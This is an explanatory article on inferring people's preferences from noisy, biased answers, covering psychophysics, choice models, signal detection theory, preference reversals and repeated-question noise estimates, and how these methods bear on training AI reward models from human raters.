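# Inferring people's preferences from noisy answers: methods from experimental psychology and economics, and their use by AI systems that question human raters

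## What can be learned from answers that vary

Preference elicitation means asking people questions to find out which options they favour. Psychologists and economists have long relied on it, and companies that build AI systems now use it on a large scale. They pay people, known as raters, to compare a language model's outputs, and then train the model on those comparisons. But people often answer the same question differently when asked twice, and a change of wording or layout can shift their answers in a consistent direction. Most methods in the field are designed to separate what a person favours from these other influences on their answers.

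Someone asks an AI system whether to repair or replace an old boiler, and a rater compares two answers. The short answer recommends replacement in three sentences. The thorough answer takes a page and covers costs, safety checks and when a repair makes sense. The rater picks the short answer on Monday, but when she sees the same pair again on Thursday, she picks the thorough one.

People commonly give different answers when asked the same question twice. In a study reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of AI answers three days apart, with their earlier choices hidden the second time. They favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. They made the same choice in 34 of the 46 cases where they had first called an answer much better, and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it slightly better. With so few cases, the second result is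 not clearly better than a coin toss. The researchers then left out the slight preferences when they trained and tested their model. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports a related pattern in two widely used datasets, where the same rater often scored two similar exchanges at least 15 points apart. Because the exchanges were not identical, some of those gaps may reflect real differences.

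Several things could explain the boiler case. The rater may have a preference, a ranking of the two answers that is distinct from any single reply. Perhaps she prefers the thorough answer and chose the other by mistake on Monday. Such a mistake is noise, variation in her replies that has no consistent direction. Or perhaps she tends to click whatever is on the left, and the two answers had swapped sides by Thursday. That would be response bias, a steady pull towards one reply whatever the options are. Or perhaps the question was which answer was more useful on Monday and which was better explained on Thursday, and the wording changed her choice. A consistent shift of that kind, with the options unchanged, is a framing effect. The two replies are consistent with all of these explanations, and also with the rater having no settled view until she was asked.

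### Three fields that measure choices

Psychophysics began as an attempt to measure sensation. Gustav Fechner, who published its founding work in 1860, and his successors asked people which of two stimuli was stronger, for instance which light was brighter. The experimenter knows the right answer and so can count errors, which become rarer as the physical difference grows. The psychometric function is the curve that relates the size of the difference to the probability of each reply. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, describe this decline in errors as one of the most robust facts in psychology and note that it also occurs where the right answer is subjective, as with favourite colours.

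Choice modelling uses choices with no right answer to infer how much people value different options, usually to forecast what they will choose next. In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone modelled the value of each option as having a random component, and economists including Daniel McFadden later turned the idea into a standard tool of applied work. Depending on the data, the estimated values describe one person or the average of a population.

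In a 1951 economics experiment, Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee offered people the same bets repeatedly. If someone took a bet about half the time, they treated that person as indifferent between taking and refusing it. They used these bets to estimate how much each participant valued different sums of money, then checked the estimates against the remaining bets. Participants did not always choose the option with the higher estimated value, but they chose it more often as the difference in value grew, which is the pattern the psychometric function describes.

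Economists had to make some assumption about errors in their statistical analyses, but they seldom discussed it. Hey (2005), in *Why We Should Not Be Silent About Noise*, criticised this silence because different assumptions about noise justify different analyses. The assumption can decide the result, as in a dataset on risky decisions cited by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues. If the analyst assumes equally large errors in every question, the data favour alternatives to expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Once the analyst lets the size of the errors vary, the alternatives offer no improvement.

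### From comparisons to a reward model

The common framework, the random utility model, assumes that each option has a fixed value, written u, and that a random error shifts this value up or down each time a person chooses. The person picks the option with the higher total. They nearly always pick an option that is much better than the other, but pick each of two similarly valued options about half the time.

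To get numbers out of this, an analyst has to pick a distribution for the error. As *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) sets out, if the difference between the two totals follows a logistic distribution (a symmetric bell shape) centred on the value gap and with its spread parameter set to 1, the result is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(x) − u(y)))

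The log-odds of choosing x over y equal the gap between their values, u(x) − u(y). The probability of choosing x is 50% when the gap is 0, 73% when it is 1, 88% when it is 2 and 95% when it is 3. Adding ten to every value changes no probability, because the gaps stay the same.

That formula, plotted against the gap, is one particular psychometric function, and its steepness varies from person to person. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) reanalysed 31,854 judgements in which 25 participants decided which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The slopes ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. With no bias to either side and a gap of one step, the participant with the shallowest slope would be correct 61% of the time, and the one with the steepest 94%. Judging bars is a perceptual task with a right answer, so these results are evidence about how much people differ in consistency,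 but only indirect evidence about raters comparing prose.

AI developers use the same formula in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a game-playing program, and asked which they preferred. They used the Bradley–Terry formula to fit a reward function to the choices, then trained the program to score highly on it. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach new behaviours such as a backflip. The team also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, reasoning that human raters make some mistakes however obvious the choice. Under this assumption, the predicted probability of a choice cannot exceed 95%, however large the gap in reward.

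The steps are much the same for language models. First, developers collect comparisons. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), raters ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. The developers then make a reward model by altering a language model to output a single number, or score, for a prompt and response. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the training rule from the Bradley–Terry formula. Training raises the probability the reward model gives to the raters' choices by raising the score of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Finally, the developers train the AI system itself to produce responses that score well.

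Suppose this process is applied to the boiler pair alone. One label favours the short answer and one favours the thorough answer, so the best-fitting gap is exactly zero. If the rater judged the pair ten times and chose the short answer in seven, the best-fitting gap would be log(7/3), or about 0.85, in favour of the short answer. The result would be the same whether she had slipped, clicked on the left or followed the wording of the question. Lambert similarly complains in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that the single score combines helpfulness, tone, length, the rater's psychology and the interface, and that developers then optimise hard against the total.

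### A majority that points the wrong way

Asking the same question many times may cancel out the errors in the answers, depending on how those errors are distributed.

Suppose a rater repeatedly compares a short answer x with a thorough answer y, and y is better by 1. Each comparison has an error that favours x by 2 with probability 0.6, or y by 3 with probability 0.4. The average error is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0. Yet the rater chooses x, the worse answer, in 60% of comparisons, because it comes out ahead by 2 − 1 = 1. In the other 40%, y comes out ahead by 1 + 3 = 4. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices gives x an advantage of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. More repetitions would make the estimate of the 60% more precise, but the model would still rank x above y.

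This is a problem of identification, the question of whether data of a given kind could settle an unknown quantity even in unlimited supply. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues state the general result, which they describe as well known to specialists: if the noise may take any shape, choice frequencies never reveal a preference between any two options. If the noise is symmetric, the option that wins the majority is the better one. But nobody observes the noise directly, so choices alone cannot confirm the symmetry. (Their own way round this is to record how long each choice takes.)

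A rater who chooses a short answer over a thorough one 60% of the time may still be better served by the thorough one. She may usually skim, and a page of text looks worse at a skim than three clean sentences do. In that case, the thorough answer is better every day and she mostly misses it. Or her needs may change, so that the short answer serves her better by 1 on 60% of days and the thorough one serves her better by 4 on the rest. Compared with always giving her the thorough answer, always giving her the short one would then gain 0.6 and lose 1.6 on an average day. In both cases, her majority choice is a bad guide for someone who has to pick one answer. It is her preference by definition only if it doesn't matter how much better one answer is than the other.

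Lopsided noise can also come from ordinary changes in a person's appetite for risk. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give the example of a choice between 1 for certain and a one-in-twenty chance of 20, made by a person whose appetite for risk varies uniformly over a range. The person takes the sure thing 60% of the time. Averaged over the range, though, the gamble is worth about 0.05 more than the sure thing, because a high appetite for risk raises the gamble's value by far more than a low one reduces it.

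Attention adds a second ambiguity. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice equal a default tendency plus the true gap in value multiplied by the attention the rater gives to that gap. An even split can then mean that two answers are close in value, or that they are far apart in a way that is hard to see. If the thorough boiler answer contains a warning about carbon monoxide that most raters skim past, a reward model will record a near-tie. Xing proves that comparisons cannot in general separate the default, the gap and the attention, because for any proposed values there are defaults that reproduce the data exactly.

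Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. Take three answers, A, B and C, in that true order of merit. Raters choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. If each pair comes up equally often, the Bradley–Terry ranking follows total wins, and B's many wins over C put it above A. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the fit recovers the choice probabilities when some set of scores can reproduce them, and otherwise gives the closest approximation that scores allow. In 15,001 votes between language models on the public site Chatbot Arena, Xing could reject the hypothesis that a single set of scores produced the results, but the best set fitted the votes nearly as well as the observed win rates did. A good fit is weak reassurance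 here, because the 60% example would pass the same test perfectly.

### Goals and errors

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) considers the extreme case in which an observer knows what a person would do in every situation, which is called the person's policy. The paper models the person as a reward function, which records what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer must recover both from the policy.

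A rater's behaviour alone does not uniquely determine her preferences. For any policy and any reward function, some planner (a way of turning rewards into behaviour) links the two, because a planner can produce the same policy whatever the reward is. Even her complete behaviour is therefore compatible with her wanting thorough answers and sometimes slipping, wanting short answers and being bad at choosing them, or wanting nothing at all. Whatever a system does to serve her, there is some reward function under which its shortfall is at least half of the worst possible.

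Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, scientists' usual way of choosing among the endless theories that fit any data, fails to pick out a sensible planner and reward function. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the two together. Any pair that fits must generate the person's policy, so it can hardly be much simpler than the policy itself. But some absurd pairs add almost nothing to the policy. One has a reward of zero everywhere and a planner that just outputs what the person does. Another has a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and a planner that takes the most immediate reward. A sensible pair has to specify how strong each human bias is and in which circumstances, which takes a lot of extra information, so a preference for simplicity would favour the absurd pairs.

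Another account can be made by reversing every want in the sensible one and replacing the planner with one that pursues the opposite of what it is given. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour is identical, and the program is barely longer. The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that when two theories predict exactly the same behaviour, no evidence ever changes their relative probability. This would hardly matter in physics, where either theory would do for making predictions, but an assistant that acted on the reversed account of the rater would work against her.

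The first theorem is beyond dispute, but other parts of the argument are less secure. The claims about simplicity depend on the programming language, because one can always invent a language in which the sensible account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann rule out such languages as unreasonable, but their criterion leaves room for judgement. They offer the claim that the sensible account is more complex as a conjecture, with qualitative support. In practice, nobody believes that the rater wants nothing, and people regularly infer one another's wishes from behaviour and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people do this using shared assumptions about what counts as roughly rational, which they did not get from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and think a few modest ones might be enough.

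That reading of the theorem seems right for anyone who designs questions. The absurd accounts are easy to dismiss, but it is hard to choose between two believable accounts that predict the same answers. For example, "she slightly favours the short answer, with symmetric noise" and "she favours the thorough answer but usually skims" both predict the same 60%.

### What question design can add

The theorem still applies to well-designed questions, since a reply to a question is one more piece of behaviour. But good design can allow more to be inferred from a modest assumption. If the two boiler answers swap positions, a rater who clicks on the left will change her choice, while a rater who favours the thorough answer will not. The inference needs only the assumption that a rater's pull to the left is about as strong in both layouts. Repeating the question without the swap would not distinguish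 the two raters, however many times it was asked.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a version of this for a simulated user who repeatedly picks among options with unknown success rates. If the user misperceives outcomes at a fixed rate, an observer who sees only the choices can only guess whether the user is biased or the options have different success rates. If the user instead discounts bad news about a favourite option, the observer can detect this by making that option fail many times in a row, because an unbiased user will give it up while a biased one will keep choosing it. The same test can be useless against the fixed kind of bias, because an intervention helps only where the competing explanations predict different reactions to it. A user who overlooks some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success reacts to a run of failures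 just as an unbiased user does.

Researchers can also use outside information to fix one of the unknowns. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a comparison of how economists and computer scientists infer goals from behaviour, describes work on professional tennis players. Economists can safely assume that a server wants to win the game. With that goal fixed, and some restrictions on the form beliefs can take, they could estimate what servers believe about their chances with different serves. The tilted bars worked in the same way, because the experimenter had set the true gap. For a rater comparing prose, a question with a known answer can show how often she errs on that question. Applying that error rate to the boiler pair requires the further assumption that she errs equally often there.

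The design of the rating task can also improve the labels. In Xing's model, halving a rater's attention roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to find out which of two similar answers is better, so buying fewer, more careful comparisons may be better. If the rater's screen highlighted the carbon monoxide warning, her choices would show a difference that had been hidden.

Even the best experimental design leaves some questions open. Asking a rater the same question repeatedly shows how much her answers vary, but finding out whether her errors are lopsided takes some further measurement or assumption. Varying the wording can show that she picks the short answer when asked which is more useful and the thorough one when asked which is better explained, but it can't establish which of those questions the AI system should be trained on.

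## Choosing the form of the question

A developer who wants a rater's view of the two boiler answers can ask for it in several ways. The rater can approve or reject a single answer, or score it from 1 to 5. She can pick one of the two, which psychologists call forced choice. Or she can name a price, such as what she would pay to get the thorough answer instead of the short one. In the laboratory, people can also give a match, by adjusting one stimulus until it seems equal to another. These forms are prone to different errors, and two of them can produce opposite rankings of the same options.

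### Separating judgement from leniency

Suppose two raters approve or reject answers whose quality the developer already knows. One approves 80% of the good answers and 40% of the bad ones, and the other approves 60% and 20%. Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1950s, separately measures how well each rater can tell good answers from bad ones and how readily she approves.

The theory assumes that every answer gives the rater an impression of its quality, and that these impressions vary. Impressions of good answers follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Impressions of bad answers follow another curve of the same width, centred lower. The rater approves an answer when her impression of it exceeds some cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative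 to the point midway between them:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here H is the share of good answers that the rater approves, and F is the share of bad ones. The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.842 and z(0.4) is −0.253. For the rater who approves 80% of good answers and 40% of bad ones, d′ is 0.842 + 0.253, or about 1.10, and c is about −0.29. The rater with rates of 60% and 20% has the same d′, but c is about +0.29. The two raters discriminate equally well, but the first is more lenient.

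Raw accuracy would hide this. If 80% of the answers in a batch are good, the lenient rater is right 76% of the time and the strict one 64%, and the figures swap if 80% are bad. Scores from 1 to 5 have the same weakness, with four cut-offs instead of one. A rater who seldom gives a 5 may just have a high standard for it.

In a forced choice, the rater doesn't need a cut-off for approval. She compares her impressions of two answers, and general leniency raises both equally, so it doesn't affect her choice. The difference between the impressions averages d′ and has a standard deviation of √2, so she picks the better answer with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of the standard bell curve below x. For both raters, this probability is 78%.

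### What a shifted curve can mean

A rater's c can reflect how good the answers look to her as well as how willing she is to say yes. Witt, Taylor and colleagues showed this in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*. They simulated people judging lines as long or short under the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which outward-pointing tails make a line look longer. When the tails changed only the apparent lengths and the cut-off stayed fixed, c changed but d′ did not. Moving the cut-off instead gave similar values, because sliding both curves up is equivalent to sliding the cut-off down. So the lenient rater may be saying yes when she is unsure, or the answers may look better to her, perhaps because she knows little about boilers.

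In *Observers can voluntarily shift their psychometric functions without losing sensitivity*, Morgan, Dillenburger and colleagues (2011) tested whether people could produce such a shift on purpose. They flashed a row of three blurred dots for a fifth of a second. Participants said whether the middle dot was above or below the line through the outer two. The middle dot had 11 possible displacements, each shown ten times per session. In the control sessions, participants answered as well as they could. In the biased sessions, they answered honestly when the direction seemed clear and pressed one agreed key when unsure. Two of the three participants also judged whether the middle dot was left or right of centre.

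The team fitted a psychometric function to each set of answers. The function's midpoint is the displacement at which the two replies are equally likely, and its spread measures imprecision. Both are percentages of the distance between neighbouring dots.

| Participant and task | Midpoint, control | Midpoint, biased | Spread, control | Spread, biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M.M., up or down | −0.57 | 1.00 | 2.11 | 2.29 |
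| S.R., up or down | −0.69 | −0.06 | 1.55 | 1.74 |
| C.W., up or down | 0.07 | 0.72 | 2.29 | 2.13 |
| M.M., left or right | −1.70 | 0.98 | 2.74 | 2.94 |
| S.R., left or right | −1.22 | 0.99 | 2.54 | 2.92 |

The midpoint moved significantly in all five comparisons, but the spread did not change significantly in any of them. In a second experiment, the computer marked answers right or wrong against a false alignment point, 1.75% away from the true one, and participants tried to earn as many "right" marks as they could. They shifted their curves without a significant loss of precision in four of five cases.

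The spread did rise slightly in four of the five comparisons in the table, so there may be a small real increase that the study could not detect. Two of the three participants also co-wrote the paper, but that matters little here because the aim was to show that people can do this, not that they usually do.

The result weakens any study whose evidence is a small shift in a curve. Morgan and colleagues had in mind an experiment in which people judged real motion differently after imagining a moving pattern. The shift was less than 30% of the curve's spread, and participants who guessed the purpose and wanted to help could have produced it by favoring one answer when unsure. Similarly, if raters approve more short answers after reading guidelines that praise brevity, they may have come to see short answers as better, or they may just be following the guidelines when unsure.

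### "Undecided" answers and varying baselines

The psychologists Miguel Ángel García-Pérez and Rocío Alcalá-Quintana agreed in a reply, *Shifts of the psychometric function*, that judgements of single stimuli cannot separate bias from perception. They called this an inherent shortcoming of the method and proposed comparisons in which people may also answer "undecided".

García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2019), in *The Do's and Don'ts of Psychophysical Methods for Interpretability of Psychometric Functions*, explain how participants could shift their curves. People make three kinds of judgement (say left, right and can't tell), and a task with two keys forces them to misreport the third. Someone who always presses "right" when unsure is in effect using only the boundary between "left" and "can't tell", while someone who always presses "left" is using only the other boundary. In both cases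 the curve moves sideways but stays just as steep. Guessing evenly between the keys adds no shift but flattens the curve, which makes the person look less precise than she is. Fechner had come to a similar view in the 1850s, when he discarded his own forced-choice experiments and let people report that they were undecided. The option fell out of use after signal detection theory arrived.

When people judge single items, an "undecided" key solves the problem only under assumptions that the answers cannot test, because the range in which a person feels unsure may be off-centre without the answers showing it. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana therefore recommend using the key for comparisons, with each pair shown in both orders. In the model from *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* (2017), an off-centre range of doubt shifts the response curves for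 the two orders in opposite directions, while a real difference in how the options look shifts them in the same direction.

Without that key, forced choice can still be biased towards one position. The rater no longer needs a standard for approval, but she must still choose when she can't tell which answer is better, and she may default to the one on the left. Suppose she finds the thorough boiler answer better on 50% of occasions and the short one better on 20%, and can't tell on the remaining 30%. If she clicks left whenever she is unsure, the thorough answer wins 80% of the time when it is on the left but only 50% when it is on the right, so a developer who always showed it on the right would record a tie.

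Morgan, Melmoth and Solomon (2013), in *Linking hypotheses underlying Class A and Class B methods*, kept the two keys and proposed forced choice with a varying baseline, or "roving pedestal". In one experiment they measured how far a tilted frame makes upright things look tilted. Participants saw two dots in turn, each at some angle from a central point, and said which was closer to vertical. One dot, the standard, was at −2, 0 or +2 degrees from true vertical, and the other was up to 4 degrees to either side of it. The order was random, and participants could not know which dot was the standard or whether either was vertical.

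If the frame adds an apparent tilt m to everything, the probability of choosing the standard is

Φ( (|b + x + m| − |b + m|) / σ )

where b is the baseline angle, x is the other dot's distance from the standard and σ is the noise. Take m = 2. With a baseline of −2, the standard looks exactly upright and tends to beat every alternative. With a baseline of 0, it tends to lose to a dot at −2. A habit such as "pick the first when unsure" cannot imitate that pattern across all three baselines, so the researchers can estimate m separately.

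The choice of method can change the size of an effect as well as its interpretation. Morgan, Melmoth and Solomon also measured an illusion in which two aligned line segments look misaligned. Three people showed biases of 3.4 to 4.2 degrees in a forced-choice task with a varying baseline, but only 0.7 to 2.9 degrees when they later judged single stimuli. The researchers could not explain the gap, though they suggested that practised participants may even out how often they press each of the two keys.

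To use the varying baseline with raters, a developer would need a quality that they can change in known steps. The number of factual errors planted in an answer might work. Developers usually ask about overall helpfulness, which they can't change in known steps.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

A choice shows which option a person favours, and a price is supposed to show by how much. The two can contradict each other. Consider a pair of bets with almost the same average payoff:

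- The safe bet has a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and a 1 in 36 chance of losing $1, for an average of $3.86.
- The long shot has an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and a 25 in 36 chance of losing $1.50, for an average of $3.85.

Many people who choose a safe bet over a long shot still demand more money to sell the long shot than to sell the safe bet. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported such preference reversals in 1971. In their first experiment, 127 of 173 participants put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

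The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the effect came from flaws in the experiments, such as the lack of real stakes. In 1979 they reported their own version, in which some participants played for money under a pricing scheme meant to reward honesty. The reversals persisted. When people chose the safe bet, they priced the long shot higher 56% of the time without real stakes and 70% of the time with them. When people chose the long shot with real stakes, they priced the safe bet higher only 13% of the time. If the reversals were just slips, equally common in both directions, the 70% and 13% rates should have been much closer.

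One common explanation is that people asked for a price start from the dollar amounts on offer, so the $16 prize affects their prices more than their choices. Whatever the cause, a researcher who asks only for choices will rank the two bets differently from one who asks only for prices, and both will find their data fairly consistent. More answers of either kind would not show which ranking is the person's preference.

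### Ratings and comparisons of AI outputs

Developers mostly choose between having people rate outputs one at a time and having them compare two, and the results can conflict. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), people judged AI answers both ways and explained their judgements. Those who compared answers talked about the differences, and one explanation called the rejected answer "a bit unnatural". Those who rated answers mostly explained why each was good, and gave both high scores. People seem to look for different things when they can see a second answer, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the conflict.

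Raters also differ greatly in leniency. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts made aesthetic judgements on a scale from 1 to 5. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) from 10% to 81%. Experts who compared items in pairs agreed with each other slightly more. The correlation between one expert's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 for comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings.

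The same study found a possible drawback to an "undecided" key. Experts could declare a tie, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the group. The researchers take this to mean that too many ties hide real differences in quality. But some experts may have seen fewer differences and reported this honestly, in which case forcing them to choose would have added guesses to the data.

Ratings of AI outputs can also bunch at the top of the scale. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 human experts scored AI outputs from 1 to 5, and the average correlation between two experts was only 0.16. Nearly all the scores were high, which left little variation to correlate, so the low correlation does not prove that the experts held different views.

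Much of the recent evidence concerns AI models acting as judges. In *PersEvalBench* (2026), five AI judges assessed 403 pairs of responses, where one response in each pair used a person's history appropriately and the other did not. When the judges scored each response alone from 1 to 5, they put the right one higher in 63.0% of pairs, tied the two in 35.9%, and put the wrong one higher in only about 1%. When they compared the two directly, they were right 89.0% of the time. Breaking the ties at random would have raised the ratings' accuracy to about 81%, so their main weakness was that they were often too coarse to separate the two responses.

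Direct comparisons are also sensitive to differences that should not matter. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), one AI judge of speech gave louder and normal recordings the same average score but chose the louder version 59% of the time when comparing them directly. The order of presentation can matter even more. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that AI judges were more reliable when comparing than when rating, but that failing to balance the order introduced a bias 1.23 times the size of the typical difference under study. The sizes of these effects may not carry over to people, though people can also favour an option because of its position.

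Raters can see two answers side by side and still score each on a scale. In *MENLO* (2025), a study covering 47 languages, AI judges scored answers more accurately when they saw two together than when they saw each alone. Examples of correct scoring did not eliminate the difference.

### Matching the form to the purpose

Comparisons suit ranking outputs and training a reward model, which depends only on differences between scores. They cannot show whether an output is good enough, because a rater would still choose one of the two boiler answers if both left out the carbon monoxide warning. A developer deciding whether answers are safe to release needs judgements of single answers, including some of known quality so that she can calculate each rater's d′ and c. If she wants to know what is wrong with an answer, she should ask raters directly. In *PersEvalBench*, neither scores nor comparisons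 showed whether a response had used the person's history too much or too little.

Asking raters to put a price on each improvement is useful when the models being compared do better on different prompts. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give the example of two models, one of which wins on two prompts through better style while the other wins on a third by removing a dangerous medical error. Counting wins favours the stylish model. Repeating the comparisons would not help, because people would choose corrected spelling nearly as reliably as corrected medical advice. They prove that no method using only such comparisons can always find the best model.

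They therefore asked five raters what they would pay to move from one response to another, and collected more than 25,000 judgements. One rater offered 6.34 to replace a spreadsheet error message with a full answer about data structures, while the offer for a slightly more informative definition of "nuclear family" was 0.13. Raters said that naming a price took 6–10% longer than just choosing. A model trained on the prices predicted held-out prices with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices. This test favoured the price-trained model, which had been trained on the same kind of answer, but Whitfill and Slocum also report that it did better on separate benchmarks such as Arena-Hard.

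The prices were hypothetical, and the method assumes that an improvement priced at 5 is worth five improvements priced at 1. Raters also priced the improvement from one response to another, not each response separately, so the data cannot show a reversal of the kind Lichtenstein and Slovic found. A developer could look for one by having raters choose between the two responses in some pairs and, on another day, price each response separately.

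## Repeating questions to measure noise

A rater chooses the short boiler answer over the thorough one, but on another day puts a higher price on the thorough one. This may be a preference reversal like those Lichtenstein and Slovic found with bets, but perhaps she would also have switched if asked to choose again. To judge how surprising the mismatch is, the developer needs to know how often she changes her answer to the same question.

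### The double-pass method

Psychophysicists measure the noise in people's answers with the double-pass method, which Burgess and Colborne applied to vision in 1988. Participants judge a set of items, then judge the same items again in shuffled order. *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations* (Neri, 2018) used blocks of 50 trials in which the last 25 repeated the first 25. Participants looked for a bright or dark bar in the middle of a row of bars of random brightness. The repeated trials showed exactly the same random bars, so differences between the patterns could not explain a changed answer.

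The experimenter then works out how much noise would produce that many changed answers. The usual model splits a participant's impression of an item into a part that depends only on the item, which stays the same on the second pass, and internal noise, which varies each time. The method estimates γ, the standard deviation of the internal noise divided by that of the item-dependent part. This requires both the share of correct answers and the share of repeated ones, because people repeat their answers when items are easy as well as when their internal noise is low.

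Neri's two main assumptions are that participants compare their impressions of the two options and pick the stronger, and that all the noise acts as if it entered at the end. The exact shape of the noise makes little difference to the estimate. Response bias can matter more, since someone who always presses the left key gives perfectly consistent answers. Neri's participants had little bias on average, and estimates that allowed for it correlated at about 0.8 with estimates that did not.

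Diependaele, Brysbaert and Neri (2012), in *How Noisy is Lexical Decision?*, used the method on a language task. Thirty-nine people decided whether strings of letters were Dutch words. Block 50 repeated the 500 strings from block 1, for most participants several weeks and more than 20,000 trials later. Participants gave the same answer to about 83% of the strings. Agreement was 90% for non-words and 76% for words, and it fell close to 50% for the rarest words. This suggests that participants were largely guessing on the rarest words, whereas researchers had usually treated a correct "yes" as a sign that the participant knew the word.

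The estimates of γ were typically around 0.6, and Diependaele and colleagues put the precision of the method at 10–20%, depending on the number of trials and participants. The difference between common and rare words suggests that one noise figure per person may not be enough. For example, a rater who is consistent about boiler advice may be guessing when she compares two poems.

### A ceiling on prediction

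Preferences have no correct answers, but agreement alone still limits how well any model can predict a rater. Suppose that she gives her more usual answer to each pair with probability p, that p is the same for every pair, and that her second answer doesn't depend on her first. She gives the usual answer twice with probability p² and the unusual one twice with probability (1 − p)², so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

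p = ½ [1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)]

The 68% agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives p = ½ (1 + √0.36) = 0.8. A perfect model, which always predicted the usual answer to each pair, would therefore match only 80% of the raters' answers.

The true ceiling is lower if some pairs are harder than others. Suppose a rater is certain about 36% of the pairs and tosses a coin for the other 64%. Her agreement is again 0.36 + 0.32 = 68%. But the perfect model now gets all of the first group and half of the second right, which is only 68% of the total. The best possible score always lies between the agreement rate and the value of p from the formula (Neri, 2015, *The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching*).

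The middle column below assumes that the differences in value between options are normally distributed around zero, and that the noise is also normally distributed. For 68% agreement, γ is then about 0.93, so the noise is nearly as large as the typical difference.

| Agreement on repeats | Ceiling if pairs are either certain or coin tosses | Ceiling if differences follow a bell curve | Ceiling if all pairs are equally hard |
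|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 72% |
| 68% | 68% | 76% | 80% |
| 75% | 75% | 82% | 85% |
| 83% | 83% | 88% | 91% |
| 90% | 90% | 93% | 95% |

The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* correctly predicted 72.8% of strong preferences. When asked again, raters gave the same answer for 73.9% of those, which puts the ceiling on accuracy between 74% and 85%. The model could therefore be anywhere from about 1 to 12 points below the ceiling. The agreement rate comes from only 46 repeated judgements, so sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 84%. Raters could answer "about the same", and switching to that counted as a change, so a forced choice might have produced more agreement.

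The ceiling applies to predicting single answers. A model could exceed it when predicting the answer a rater would give most often, if the developer asked her the same question enough times to find out which answer that is.

Memory makes people look more consistent than they are. Suppose a rater's real agreement is 68%, but she recognises 30% of the repeated pairs and copies her earlier answers. Her measured agreement rises to about 78%, and the highest possible ceiling appears to be 87% instead of 80%. Learning usually makes raters look less consistent, because a rater who has learned about boilers between the two passes may change her answer for good reason. Diependaele and colleagues found only modest practice effects, with accuracy rising by 5% for words and falling by 2% for non-words.

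Developers sometimes estimate a ceiling from agreement between raters instead. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' judgements of AI-generated graphics, has five raters for each pair, and the average rater sides with the panel's majority 74.1% of the time. That figure reflects both noise and differences in taste. A three-to-two split could come from five people who can't decide, or from three who firmly favour one design and two who firmly favour the other. Asking each rater again would help distinguish these cases.

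Raters' agreement with their own earlier answers can differ considerably from their agreement with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged on a five-point scale how similar two AI responses were. When they saw pairs again after a long delay, with the order reversed, every score was within one point of the original. That is a generous standard, because two random scores would meet it 52% of the time. Different raters agreed much less about similarity of meaning, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

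Developers can also estimate internal noise directly when raters answer on a scale. *Forgetting in visual working memory* extends the double-pass calculation to ratings by giving each level of the scale its own cut-off, as signal detection theory does.

### Lapses and attention checks

Some errors have nothing to do with how close the options are. A rater may look away, press the wrong key or stop reading. Psychophysicists call these lapses and add a lapse rate, λ, to the psychometric function. If a rater answers at random whenever she lapses,

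P(choose x) = λ/2 + (1 − λ) F(gap)

where F is the curve she would follow if she always paid attention. The allowance for random answers that Christiano and colleagues made is this formula with λ = 0.1.

In 2001, Felix Wichmann and Jeremy Hill showed that even a few lapses can badly distort a fitted curve if the analyst assumes there are none. An error on an obvious question is nearly impossible under a steep curve, so such an error makes the whole fitted curve shallower. Wichmann and Hill recommended estimating the lapse rate along with the rest of the curve, but capping it at about 6%.

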